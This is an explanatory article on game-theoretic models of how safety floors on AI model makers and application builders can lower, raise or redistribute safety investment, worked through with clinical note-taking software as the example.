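# Can AI regulation backfire by shifting developer investment away from safety? Game-theoretic models of regulated and unregulated competition

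## What it means for a safety rule to backfire

A safety rule backfires when it leaves a product less safe than it would have been with no rule. Several economists and computer scientists have built game-theoretic models of how this could happen in artificial intelligence. In these models, each firm makes its most profitable choice given the law and what other firms do. In some, a legal minimum lowers safety because a firm it doesn't cover spends less on safety. In others, a minimum standard never lowers safety investment, and a standard in the right place can raise both safety and profits.

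Medical note-taking software shows what is at stake. It records a consultation and uses a language model to draft notes for the doctor to check. Abridge, an American firm that makes such software, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. It trains some of its own models and runs other features on models from large developers such as OpenAI (Asawa, Sanders and Gupta, 2026, *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI’s GPT-5.5*).

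The drafts contain mistakes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft that replaced the stomach drug pantoprazole with the Dutch word for plant care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found a hallucination rate (statements with no basis in the consultation) of 1.47 percent and an omission rate of 3.45 percent. They judged 44 percent of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

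Both firms can spend money to make such mistakes rarer. OpenAI (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 600,000 of its models' outputs. Abridge tests each new model against criteria that physicians wrote and releases only those that pass. But neither firm can do all the safety work alone. Benjamin Laufer also uses a clinical-notes product as an example in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* He points out that the developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, while the software firm cannot easily find weaknesses it inherited from the model.

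Now suppose the software firm sells to hospitals in England. The clinical safety standard DCB0129 requires suppliers of digital health products to verify that their products are safe, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies this requirement to every product for NHS use, whether or not it is a medical device. The duty falls on the firm that supplies the notes product, not on a developer that only licenses out the underlying model. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for both. What does the developer do with its own safety budget when it knows that another firm must answer for the finished product?

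### The parts the models share

In the game-theoretic models, a model maker builds a general-purpose AI model, and an application builder adapts it and sells the product. The regulator moves first by announcing a safety floor, a legal minimum level of safety that a firm's model or product must reach. The model maker then decides how safe to make its model. The application builder sees that level of safety and decides how much more safety to add, and customers pay for the finished product.

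The firms also bargain over money. In the two-firm model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), they agree before investing on the fraction δ of the product's revenue that goes to the model maker. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), several competing builders negotiate access fees after the model maker has invested in safety. In both models, a firm earns its part of the income minus what it spent. Both also assume that the regulator strictly enforces the floor, so firms cannot cheat, and a firm that cannot meet the floor at a profit leaves the market.

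Models of races between developers instead involve rival labs that work in parallel and compete for a prize. Each lab chooses how to divide scarce resources between speed and safety, or how much of its computing power to devote to making AI systems more capable. The regulator decides in advance what to limit and for which labs.

All of this assumes that safety is a quantity. A safety floor in the models is a number, much like a cap on invented statements per thousand sentences, but real rules seldom take that form. DCB0129, for example, requires a written safety case.

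Each firm's best choice depends on what the others do, so economists solve the models for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could gain by changing only its own. When firms move in turn, economists use backward induction. They first work out what the last mover would do in every situation it might face, then what the earlier mover would choose knowing this.

Some invented numbers show the method. A notes product brings in £2 million for each point of safety, and the two firms split the money equally (δ = 1/2). The model maker can add three points for £2 million, or none. The builder pays £0.5 million for each of its first two points and £1.2 million for each further one. An extra point earns the builder £1 million, so it adds exactly two, whatever the model maker has done. The model maker, foreseeing this, compares two lines:

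- add three points: the product reaches 5, and the model maker keeps 5 − 2 = £3 million;
- add none: the product reaches 2, and the model maker keeps £2 million.

It adds three, and the equilibrium is a product with five points of safety. This is the unregulated outcome, meaning the safety, performance and profits that the firms reach when there is no floor. Firms may still spend something on safety in this outcome, because customers dislike errors. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) cites a researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health who said that the United States has no federal safeguard to vet note-taking software, yet Abridge still monitors how clinicians edit and rate its notes.

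In this literature, a weak rule is a floor at or below the safety level of the unregulated outcome. This differs from everyday usage, such as Michael Dickens's (2026) in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, where "weak" means light-touch rules that fall well short of an international ban on superintelligent AI. A rule that is weak in the technical sense can still cost a firm a great deal, as it does the builder below.

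### Four results under one name

Suppose the regulator now sets a floor on the finished product and holds only the builder to it. Backward induction with the same numbers gives:

| Floor | Model maker adds | Builder adds | Safety of the product | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 5 | £7.0 million |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | £4.6 million |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | £6.2 million |

With a floor of 4, the model maker can add nothing and rely on the builder to supply all four points, which the builder does because it still clears £0.6 million. The model maker keeps £4 million instead of £3 million, and the product's safety drops from 5 to 4. This fits the formal definition from Laufer and colleagues, in which a game exhibits backfiring when some floor $\theta$ above zero gives $\beta(\theta) < \beta(0)$, where $\beta(\theta)$ is the safety of the finished product under that floor. The definition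 compares the product's safety with the unregulated outcome, not with the floor (which the product meets) or with what the regulator hoped for.

The rule raises the two firms' combined safety spending from £3 million to £3.4 million, but the product is less safe because the work has moved to the firm that pays more for it. A claim that a rule "reduces investment in safety" therefore needs checking against the safety of the product.

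The definition also implies that a floor on the finished product can backfire only if it is weak. If a product must reach 5, the builder has to either meet that level or withdraw it. But this guarantee doesn't extend to any dangers of the technology that the floor doesn't measure.

The floor of 6 produces a result that people often confuse with backfiring. The model maker's contribution falls from three points to zero, as before, but total safety rises to 6. Someone who looked only at the model maker's budget could not tell the two floors apart. In both cases the product exactly meets the floor, which economists call minimal compliance.

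A milder effect occurs when firms undo part of a rule's gain by changing something the rule leaves free, most obviously their speed. Suppose extra testing would cut the risk of a serious accident from 20 percent to 10 percent if developers kept their old pace, but they move faster in response and the risk settles at 14 percent. They have offset four of the ten percentage points, and the public still faces a risk six points lower than before. The rule backfires only if the offset exceeds the whole gain.

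In the remaining usage, a rule backfires when it raises safety but lowers welfare or innovation. In the table, the floor of 6 makes the product safer but cuts joint profit from £7 million to £6.2 million. Tsoy similarly finds that strict floors raise safety investment but cut profits, and so might slow the adoption of AI or push the model maker out of the market. Whether society loses depends on which benefits and harms are counted. Tsoy's main measure, market welfare, adds consumers' benefit from the products to the firms' profits, but does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. A notes product with fewer wrong drug names could therefore score worse on that measure and still be better for patients.

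### When one firm's spending replaces another's

Two firms' safety investments are substitutes if an increase in one makes the other less worthwhile, and complements if it makes the other more worthwhile. The models reach different conclusions mostly because they differ in which of these holds and how strongly.

Error-checking tends to be a substitute for better model training. At a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent, a thousand sentences contain about fifteen hallucinations, and a checking tool that catches four in five removes twelve. If the model maker halves the rate through better training, the same tool removes only six for the same price, so the builder has less reason to pay for it.

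Abridge's experience with OpenAI's models looks more like a case of complements. Asawa and colleagues gave the older GPT-5.2 additional tools for looking up medical evidence and adjusted its instructions, but saw no meaningful gain in how much of the relevant clinical content its answers covered. With GPT-5.5, the additional tools did improve coverage, and the safety profile did not worsen. Abridge was a launch partner reporting its own results, and the gain was in clinical quality more than in safety narrowly defined. Still, the better model made Abridge's own work more valuable, which is what makes the two complements. When firms' safety efforts are complements, a rule that makes one firm do more also gives the other a reason to do more.

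A rule can also change how the two firms' efforts relate. In the worked example without a floor, their efforts were neither substitutes nor complements, because the builder added two points whatever the model maker did. If the model maker held back, the product got worse and the model maker lost revenue. The floor of 4 weakened this incentive to invest because it obliged the builder to make up most of the shortfall.

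Substitution makes a product less safe only if one firm withdraws more than the other adds. Under the floor of 4, the model maker withdraws three points and the builder adds two, so safety falls. Under the floor of 6, the model maker again withdraws three but the builder adds four, so safety rises. In Tsoy's model, builders also spend less on safety when the model maker spends more, but total safety never falls, because each builder aims for a certain overall level of safety training and makes up whatever the model maker hasn't provided. If the target is 100 units and the model maker raises its contribution from 30 to 50, the builder cuts its own from 70 to 50 and the total stays at 100. If the model maker contributes 120, the builder contributes nothing and the total is 120.

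The main papers study different firms and reach different conclusions. Laufer and colleagues hold that a weak safety floor on application builders alone can make products less safe, and that suitable floors on both firms can raise safety and leave both better off. Tsoy finds that floors on either level never reduce safety investment, though strict ones may reduce profits and adoption. For races between developers, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, argue that policy changes the risk by changing how firms divide resources between speed and safety, and that several kinds of intervention improve welfare in some environments. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, concludes that safety audits that do not limit speed do not slow the race, and that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds every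 competing developer equally.

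## The case that weak rules on application builders make products less safe

The argument that a weak rule backfires comes from a game with two firms, in which a single number represents safety. Laufer and colleagues presented this game in a March 2025 preprint. Their July 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* replaces it with a larger game in which the firms also choose how well the product performs. Safety falls for the same reason in both, and the smaller game is simple enough to solve by hand.

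### The game without a floor

A model maker builds a model with safety level $\beta_0$. An application builder raises the level to $\beta_1$ and sells the product, which earns $r\beta_1$. The constant $r$ is what customers pay for one more unit of safety. The model maker receives the revenue share $\delta$ and the builder keeps the rest. Each firm pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that grows with the square of the amount, so their profits are:

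$$\text{Model maker:}\quad \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2$$

$$\text{Builder:}\quad (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ measure how expensive safety work is for each firm. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement of the same size costs more than the last. With $c_0 = 1$, raising safety from 0 to 0.1 costs the model maker 0.01, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 costs 0.09.

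The moves follow the usual order. The regulator announces a safety floor $\theta$ for the finished product, the firms agree on $\delta$, and the model maker chooses $\beta_0$ before the builder chooses $\beta_1$. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing. The builder can add safety to the model but cannot remove any.

Backward induction starts with the builder. Without a floor, one more unit of safety earns it $(1-\delta)r$ and costs it $2c_1$ times the amount it has already added. It therefore stops at

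$$\beta_1-\beta_0=\frac{(1-\delta)r}{2c_1}.$$

The model maker's level does not appear on the right-hand side, so the builder adds the same amount to a careless model as to a careful one. If the model maker does one unit less, the finished product is one unit less safe and the model maker loses $\delta r$ in revenue. This potential loss is its whole reason to invest. It stops where the next unit would cost as much as it earns, at $\beta_0 = \delta r/(2c_0)$, and the product reaches

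$$\beta_1=\frac{\delta r}{2c_0}+\frac{(1-\delta)r}{2c_1}.$$

### What a floor changes

Suppose the regulator now requires the finished product to reach $\theta$. If the builder's usual addition already takes the product past $\theta$, the builder changes nothing. Otherwise, the builder must make up whatever shortfall the model maker leaves, and will normally stop exactly at $\theta$.

This removes the model maker's reason to invest. The product sells for $r\theta$ whether the model maker did a lot or nothing, so its income stays at $\delta r\theta$ and every unit it cuts is a pure saving. Its only worry is that the builder might leave. The builder will stay as long as its share of the revenue covers the cost of filling the gap, which means that the model maker has to contribute at least

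$$\max\left(0,\ \theta-\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)r\theta}{c_1}}\right).$$

The model maker therefore compares its old investment and revenue with this bare minimum and a revenue of $\delta r\theta$.

Laufer and colleagues call the model maker's cut a form of free-riding. They compare the model to a base camp from which the builder climbs. If the model maker knows how high the builder has to go, it can set the camp lower. They also point out that the model maker may have wanted more safety from the builder all along, and the floor commits the builder to a level that the model maker could not have imposed by itself. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who could then relax their own checks.

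### A worked example

Set $c_0=c_1=r=1$ and split the revenue equally, so that $\delta = 1/2$. Without a floor, each firm adds 0.25, the product reaches 0.5, and each firm earns $0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.25^2 = 0.1875$. Different floors on the builder then give:

| Floor | Model maker adds | Builder adds | Safety of the product | Model maker's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
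| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 2 | – | – | no product | 0 | 0 |

Floors up to 0.375 change nothing. If the model maker contributes nothing and leaves the builder to reach the floor $\theta$ alone, it earns half of the revenue, or $\theta/2$. This exceeds the 0.1875 it earns by contributing as before only when the floor is above 0.375. With a floor of 0.3, for example, it would earn only 0.15.

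When the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, the model maker contributes nothing and the product's safety drops to the floor. At a floor of 0.4, the model maker's half of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves the 0.0625 it used to spend on safety, so its profit rises slightly. The builder's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, but the builder stays because leaving would earn it nothing. As in the clinical-notes example, the firms together spend more on safety (0.16, up from 0.125) and get a less safe product.

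When the floor is between 0.5 and 2, safety rises with it. The builder's half of the revenue no longer covers the cost of doing all the work, so the model maker contributes just enough to keep the builder from leaving, and the builder makes zero profit. Above 2, the product would lose money however the two divided the work, so nobody develops it.

Some of these floors raise the model maker's profit, which peaks at about 0.42 when the floor is 1.125, more than twice what it earns without a rule. The builder loses from every floor that has any effect. In the preprint, Laufer and colleagues note that rules on builders alone often leave the model maker better off because it can extract the builder's surplus. A model maker could therefore have a selfish reason to support rules that apply only to builders, including rules that make products safer.

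### The theorem and its proof

The example is not a fluke of the numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every one-number game with squared costs, and for every $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, some floor on the builder below the unregulated level backfires. The proof goes through five lemmas, which in words are:

1. Any outcome in which the builder goes beyond the floor was also available without the floor.
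2. Only a floor below the unregulated level can backfire, which follows from the definition.
3. Such a floor backfires only if the builder lands exactly on it. The unregulated outcome is still legal, and the model maker already preferred it to every alternative in which the builder goes beyond the floor.
4. If the builder is going to land on the floor anyway, the model maker does best by contributing the bare minimum that keeps the builder in the market.
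5. When the floor is only slightly below the unregulated level, contributing that minimum earns the model maker more than the unregulated outcome did.

Only the last lemma takes much work to prove. Let the floor be a small amount $\varepsilon$ below the unregulated level. If the builder can afford to do all the safety work, the model maker can do none, which saves its whole cost, $c_0\beta_0^2 = \delta^2r^2/(4c_0)$, and loses it $\delta r\varepsilon$ in revenue. This is profitable whenever $\varepsilon < \delta r/(4c_0)$. If the builder can't afford to do all the work, the model maker can still do less, because the builder was making a profit in the unregulated outcome and will accept some extra work rather than leave.

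A second preprint, from June 2025, describes a milder version of the cut, which I think shows most clearly why the result is so general.

In their appendix, Laufer and colleagues set the safety floor $\varepsilon$ below the unregulated level and let the model maker cut its contribution to safety by $2\varepsilon$. The builder has to make up half of that cut to meet the floor, so the product's safety falls by only $\varepsilon$. Before the cut, the model maker's last unit of safety cost $\delta r$ and earned $\delta r$. The model maker therefore profits from the cut, because it saves about $2\delta r\varepsilon$ and loses only $\delta r\varepsilon$ in revenue.

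This comparison seems to require only that revenue is proportional to safety, that costs rise smoothly, and that both firms contribute at a profit when there is no rule. Costs do not have to grow with the square of the amount added. In the first preprint, Laufer and colleagues expected their proof to carry over almost unchanged to costs that grow with the $k$th power of that amount, for any $k$ of 2 or more. They are more cautious in the published version, where they leave more complex polynomial costs and exponential costs as open questions.

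The theorem excludes the extreme revenue share $\delta = 0$ because the model maker contributes nothing there and so has nothing to withdraw. It also excludes the other extreme, $\delta = 1$, because the builder would earn nothing and would leave if it had to fill any gap.

The published theorem covers the larger game and holds if both firms would invest in both performance and safety without a rule. As printed, it places the backfiring floor just below $\beta_0$, the model maker's own unregulated level, but the argument works only if the floor is just below $\beta_1$, the level of the finished product. In the worked example, a floor just under 0.25 would change nothing, while one just under 0.5 backfires.

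### How far safety can fall

A theorem that some safety floor backfires could hold only for a range of floors too narrow to matter, so the width of that range is important. The width is also the largest possible fall in safety, since under a floor in that range the product's safety drops exactly to the floor.

With squared costs, the average unit of the model maker's contribution costs half as much as the last unit. The model maker therefore gains by dropping its whole contribution as long as the product's safety falls by less than half of what the model maker used to add. In the worked example it used to add 0.25, so the band is 0.125 wide and safety can fall by at most a quarter. Steeper costs narrow the band: if costs grow with the cube of the amount added, the fraction is a third instead of a half.

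The revenue share matters too. With $c_0=c_1=r=1$ the unregulated level is 0.5 whatever $\delta$ is. The model maker earns $\delta/2-\delta^2/4$ without a rule and $\delta\theta$ if it contributes nothing under a floor, so it cuts when

$$\theta > \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\delta}{4}.$$

The band is then $\delta/4$ wide. It runs from 0.45 to 0.5 when the model maker gets a fifth of the revenue, and from 0.35 to 0.5 when it gets three-fifths. The band is wider in the second case because a model maker with a larger share was contributing more and so has more to save.

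Laufer and colleagues conclude that the band is wider and safety falls further when $\delta$ is large. This is right for most values of $\delta$. Once $\delta$ passes 2/3, however, the builder's share is too small to pay for the whole job at the bottom of the band, so the model maker has to keep contributing there. The band then widens more slowly, reaching about 0.21 when $\delta$ is around 0.9, before shrinking to nothing as $\delta$ approaches 1.

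A rule does damage only if its floor falls in this band, and regulators cannot directly observe what firms would do without a rule. But a regulator could naturally set such a floor by writing a slightly less demanding version of current practice into law, so that most firms already comply. That would put the floor just below the unregulated level.

### Bargaining over the revenue share

So far $\delta$ has been fixed. If the firms choose it after they learn of the floor, they might be able to find a split that keeps the model maker investing.

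Laufer and colleagues work through an example with a floor of 0.49 and the same costs as above. The firms pick the $\delta$ that gives the largest combined profit, which is 1/2 without the floor and 351/400, or about 0.88, with it. With the floor, each firm adds 0.245 instead of 0.25, so the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. This proves that a floor can backfire even when the firms bargain, but safety falls by only 2 percent. The split of profit changes much more, with the model maker getting 0.36995 and the builder nothing.

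A builder would probably not sign this agreement unless the model maker compensated it in some other way. A bargain that gives the two firms equal profits seems more plausible. With the floor still at 0.49, that bargain would set $\delta$ at 0.255. The model maker would contribute nothing, safety would again be 0.49, and each firm would earn about 0.125, a third less than without the rule. Laufer and colleagues report simulations in which the same floor also backfires under several other bargaining rules.

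Bargaining protects safety when the floor is somewhat lower. At a floor of 0.4 with $\delta$ fixed at 1/2, safety falls to 0.4. But if the firms lower $\delta$ to just under 0.4, the model maker no longer gains by dropping its contribution, and the product's safety stays at 0.5. Their combined profit is then 0.37, down only slightly from 0.375. Firms that maximise combined profit would lower $\delta$ in this way for floors up to about 0.44, which roughly halves the range of floors that backfire. Laufer and colleagues likewise describe backfiring under bargaining in the larger game as confined to a narrow set of values, with modest effects on safety.

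### From the game to real markets

There is little evidence yet of anything like this happening in AI. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this and offer comparisons with other technologies instead of measurements.

In the mid-1990s, an American court held the internet service Prodigy, which had hired moderators, liable for what its users posted. CompuServe, which did not moderate, escaped liability. Congress then passed Section 230, which shields such services from liability as publishers, partly because it worried that providers would stop moderating. The episode shows patchy legal rules discouraging care, but it involved liability rather than a minimum standard, and no downstream firm had to make up for what a provider left undone.

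Amazon's use of delivery contractors is closer to the game, because an upstream firm influences the danger while the legal duty falls on the firms downstream. Investigations documented fatal crashes involving firms that delivered for Amazon, and strict policies that Amazon used to pressure those firms. Amazon denies liability and argues that the contractor is responsible. Showing that the rules backfired would require comparing the crashes with those that would have happened if contractors had no safety duties, and Laufer and colleagues cite no such comparison.

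The argument for AI therefore leans heavily on the game's assumptions, and several of them are doubtful.

**A weak rule can make products less safe only if the market already rewards safety.** Laufer and colleagues point out that if firms would invest nothing in safety without a rule, no rule can lower that investment. A hospital may well pay for a product that invents fewer drug names. It has less reason to pay for protection against harms to strangers, so firms make little voluntary effort to prevent those harms, and a weak rule has little effort to displace.

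**Everyone knows the floor and nobody can evade it.** The model maker cuts its safety contribution because it is certain that the builder will make up the difference. Suppose we split the builder in the worked example into many small identical ones, and the model maker expects half of them to ignore the rule. Those builders add only their usual 0.25, so every cut still reduces the model maker's revenue from their products. With this lax enforcement, the model maker still makes a cut, but it contributes 0.125 instead of nothing, and the backfiring band shrinks to between 0.4375 and 0.5.

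The same arithmetic applies if all builders obey but the rule covers only some of them. A general-purpose model has many uses, so a rule on medical software might cover only a tenth of its maker's sales. The maker would then cut its contribution only from 0.25 to 0.225, and the band would run from 0.4875 to 0.5, so the danger would nearly disappear for the medical products.

The other nine-tenths of products are built on the weaker model, and no rule requires anyone to repair it, so their safety falls from 0.5 to 0.475. This happens under strict floors too. With a floor of 0.6 on the medical products, those products become safer, but average safety across all products drops to 0.4875. The guarantee that a strict floor cannot backfire holds only for the product under the rule, not for everything else that builders make from the same model. A single floor across different uses can also do harm.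 In an illustration in the first preprint, Laufer and colleagues apply one floor to builders in three fields. Two of the three products become less safe, and total safety falls.

**The analysis includes only one model maker.** At a floor of 0.4, the builder earns 0.04 from a model whose maker has stopped investing. If a rival offered the same revenue split and a model at the old level of 0.25, the builder would earn 0.1875 again, so it would switch or even pay the rival extra. Laufer and colleagues agree that competition between model makers could plausibly soften the effect. How much depends on whether builders can tell a safer model from a less safe one before committing to one.

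**The contract cannot reward the model maker for safety.** The firms agree on the model maker's share of revenue before anyone invests, and the model maker collects that share however little it contributes. If the builder could make payment depend on the model passing a safety test, the model maker would lose money by cutting its safety investment. Laufer and colleagues accept that other contracts might lead to different results. In the model by Tsoy, who finds no backfiring, firms negotiate access fees after the model maker has invested, so a safer model can earn it a higher fee. Laufer and colleagues favour setting a minimum safety standard for the model maker as well.

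## The case that rules on both levels raise safety and profits

Adding a second floor, on the model maker, can raise both safety and profits. In the worked example, where $c_0=c_1=r=1$ and the firms split the revenue equally, each firm adds 0.25 to safety without a rule, so the product reaches 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875. If the law requires the model to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, each firm adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives half of the revenue of 1. Safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises by a third, to 0.25.

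The two floors raise profits by requiring investment that the firms could have made without the law but would not have. A firm that adds a unit of safety pays the whole cost and gets only half of the revenue, so it stops when the next unit would cost it 0.5, even though that unit would bring the two firms 1 in total. A single company that owned both businesses would continue until the next unit cost 1, which means adding 0.5 units at each stage. The floors make the separate firms invest as that single company would.

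### The theorem

Laufer and colleagues prove that such floors exist in every one-number game with squared costs, for any revenue share $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1. If $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are the unregulated safety levels of the model and the product, then for some small $\varepsilon$ above zero the floors

$$\theta_G=\beta_0+\varepsilon,\qquad \theta_D=\beta_1+2\varepsilon$$

on the model maker and the builder leave both firms with more profit than they would earn without a rule. The product's floor rises by $2\varepsilon$ because each firm has to add $\varepsilon$ more than before.

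Both firms comply minimally, since each was already investing as much as suited it. The product earns an extra $2r\varepsilon$, of which the model maker gets $2\delta r\varepsilon$. Its costs rise by $2c_0\beta_0\varepsilon + c_0\varepsilon^2$, and because $\beta_0=\delta r/(2c_0)$, the first of these terms equals $\delta r\varepsilon$. The same steps work for the builder, so the changes in profit are:

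$$\text{Model maker:}\quad \delta r\varepsilon-c_0\varepsilon^2$$

$$\text{Builder:}\quad (1-\delta)r\varepsilon-c_1\varepsilon^2$$

Each firm pays for its own extra work but earns revenue from both firms' extra work. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the squared terms hardly matter, so both firms gain.

The theorem guarantees only that some small increase works, but in the example a wide range of increases does. Each firm's gain is $0.5\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$, which peaks at $\varepsilon=0.25$, where the floors are 0.5 and 1. The gain falls to zero at $\varepsilon=0.5$, where the floors are 0.75 and 1.5. At that point the firms earn the same as they would without a rule, and the product is three times as safe.

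In the larger game, where firms also invest in performance, Laufer and colleagues prove the same result if safety work and performance work don't raise or lower each other's costs too much. They suggest that the firms might not gain if work on one makes work on the other much cheaper. This restriction looks unnecessary, because the proof in their June 2025 preprint leaves out the part of the cost increase proportional to $\varepsilon$. With that part restored, both firms still gain, and they gain more when the two kinds of work lower each other's costs.

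### Why a promise is not enough

Both firms would earn more if each added 0.5, so they might agree to do so. Suppose they do, and the model maker, which moves first, keeps its word. The builder now has a model at 0.5. If it adds the promised 0.5, it earns 0.25. If it adds only its usual 0.25, the product reaches 0.75 and the builder earns $0.375-0.0625=0.3125$, so it breaks the promise. The model maker ends up with 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it would have earned without the deal. Because it expects this, it doesn't make the extra investment.

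Laufer and colleagues liken this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does better still by defecting. A floor of 1 on the product prevents the builder from stopping at 0.75, and the model maker can invest knowing this. The law works as a commitment device, binding a firm to a promise it would otherwise break so that others can rely on it. In the example, the law raises the firms' combined profit from 0.375 to 0.5, so together they would pay up to 0.125 to have it.

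Renegotiating the revenue share can't achieve the same thing. A larger share for one firm gives it more reason to invest and the other firm less, and with these costs no split raises the combined profit above 0.375.

However, a different contract might, such as one in which the builder agrees to pay a large penalty unless the product reaches 1. This weakens the argument that the firms need a law. To enforce a floor of 1, a regulator must be able to measure whether a product meets it, and a court or private auditor could use the same measurement to enforce a contract. The law has a clear advantage only where private enforcement is harder, such as when a model maker would have to inspect thousands of builders.

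### One floor or two

The alternatives to a joint rule are a floor on the model alone or a floor on the product alone. In the worked example they compare as follows:

| Floor on the model | Floor on the product | Safety of the product | Model maker's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
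| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor on the model alone has the same result as the broken promise. The model maker meets the floor, while the builder adds its usual 0.25 and collects most of the benefit. This rule can't backfire, because the builder adds 0.25 however safe the model already is. But it can't raise the product's safety above about 0.93, because the model maker loses money and withdraws if the floor exceeds about 0.68.

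A safety floor of 1 on the product alone makes the product as safe as the joint rule does, but the builder earns nothing. A floor at only one level shifts profit towards the firm it leaves unregulated, and only the joint rule makes both firms better off.

A low floor on the model is enough to prevent backfiring. With a product floor of 0.4 and no floor on the model, the model maker stops contributing because it saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue. If the law also requires the model to reach $\theta_G$, dropping to that minimum saves only $0.0625-\theta_G^2$. Once $\theta_G$ passes about 0.112, the saving is smaller than the lost revenue, so the model maker goes back to contributing 0.25 and the product returns to 0.5. Meeting that floor adds no cost, since it is less than half of what the model maker contributes voluntarily.

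More generally, for product floors $\theta_D$ between 0.375 and 0.5, the floor on the model must be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta_D}{2}-\frac{3}{16}}.$$

This is about 0.19 for a product floor of 0.45 and approaches 0.25 as the product floor approaches 0.5. A small cut then costs the model maker very little revenue, so only a floor near its usual contribution removes the temptation to make one.

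### What the regulator has to know

To find floors that benefit both firms, a regulator needs to know how much safety each firm would provide without a rule, what further safety would cost each one, and how they divide the revenue. The firms know much of this but have reasons to mislead the regulator. The builder would like a strict floor on the model and none on the product. It earns 0.40 when the model's floor is 0.68, just below the level at which the model maker withdraws. The model maker would prefer a floor on the product alone.

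The dangerous mistake is to set the product's floor slightly below the unregulated level and require little or nothing of the model maker. If the regulator instead underestimates both firms' efforts in the same proportion, and sets floors of 0.22 for the model and 0.44 for the product, nothing changes. In this example, no pair of floors backfires if the model's floor is half the product's.

If both floors are above the unregulated levels, mistakes in setting them mostly affect which firm profits. With the model's floor at 0.5, both firms gain as long as the product's floor is between 0.875 and about 1.10. Below that range the model maker does worse than without a rule, and above it the builder does, but the product is still safer in both cases. With much stricter floors of 1 for the model and 2 for the product, both firms only break even, and beyond that nobody makes the product.

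Misjudging costs can have a similar effect. If safety work costs the builder twice as much as the regulator believes ($c_1=2$), the floors of 0.5 and 1 cut its profit from about 0.16 to zero.

A cautious regulator could start by setting the model's safety floor at the model maker's current level, 0.25. That floor rules out backfiring whatever the product's floor is, and the regulator needs to know only one number. Setting it slightly too high does little damage. A floor of 0.3 on the model alone lowers the model maker's profit by 0.0025 and raises the product's safety to 0.55.

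Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares in the larger game and found that mutual gains occur under a wider set of rules than backfiring does. In the worked example, on a plot of all pairs of floors, the pairs that benefit both firms cover four times the area of the pairs that backfire. But regulators don't choose floors at random, so the areas are a poor guide to how likely each outcome is. Laufer and colleagues present their results as proof that these outcomes are possible, not as policy advice, and they did not fit the numbers to any real market.

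### Why AI firms ask for regulation

In their first preprint, Laufer and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why firms openly call for regulation, since profit-seeking firms should want rules that let them rely on each other. This suggestion does not appear in the main text of the published paper.

There were many such calls in 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a 60-to-90-day pause before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. An Axios article republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits the same day. In January, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Amodei had said he would prefer slower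 progress, but that it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down.

The theorem doesn't explain Amodei's request for rules on companies like his own, although a similar commitment problem between rival labs might. Amodei is worried about rival developers' promises, whereas the theorem concerns a model maker and the builder it supplies. In the two-firm game, a floor on the model alone lowers the model maker's profit once it requires more than the firm already does. A model maker thinking only about its dealings with builders would therefore ask for rules on builders, or on both.

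Critics argue instead that large firms want rules that burden their competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of small custom models cannot. E. J. Antoni makes the same argument in Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), adding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take nearly 90 percent of AI revenue. In Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Erick Erickson points out that Amodei's September essay asked for audits but did not mention product liability. An audit costs a large firm little relative to its revenue, while liability grows with the harm its products cause.

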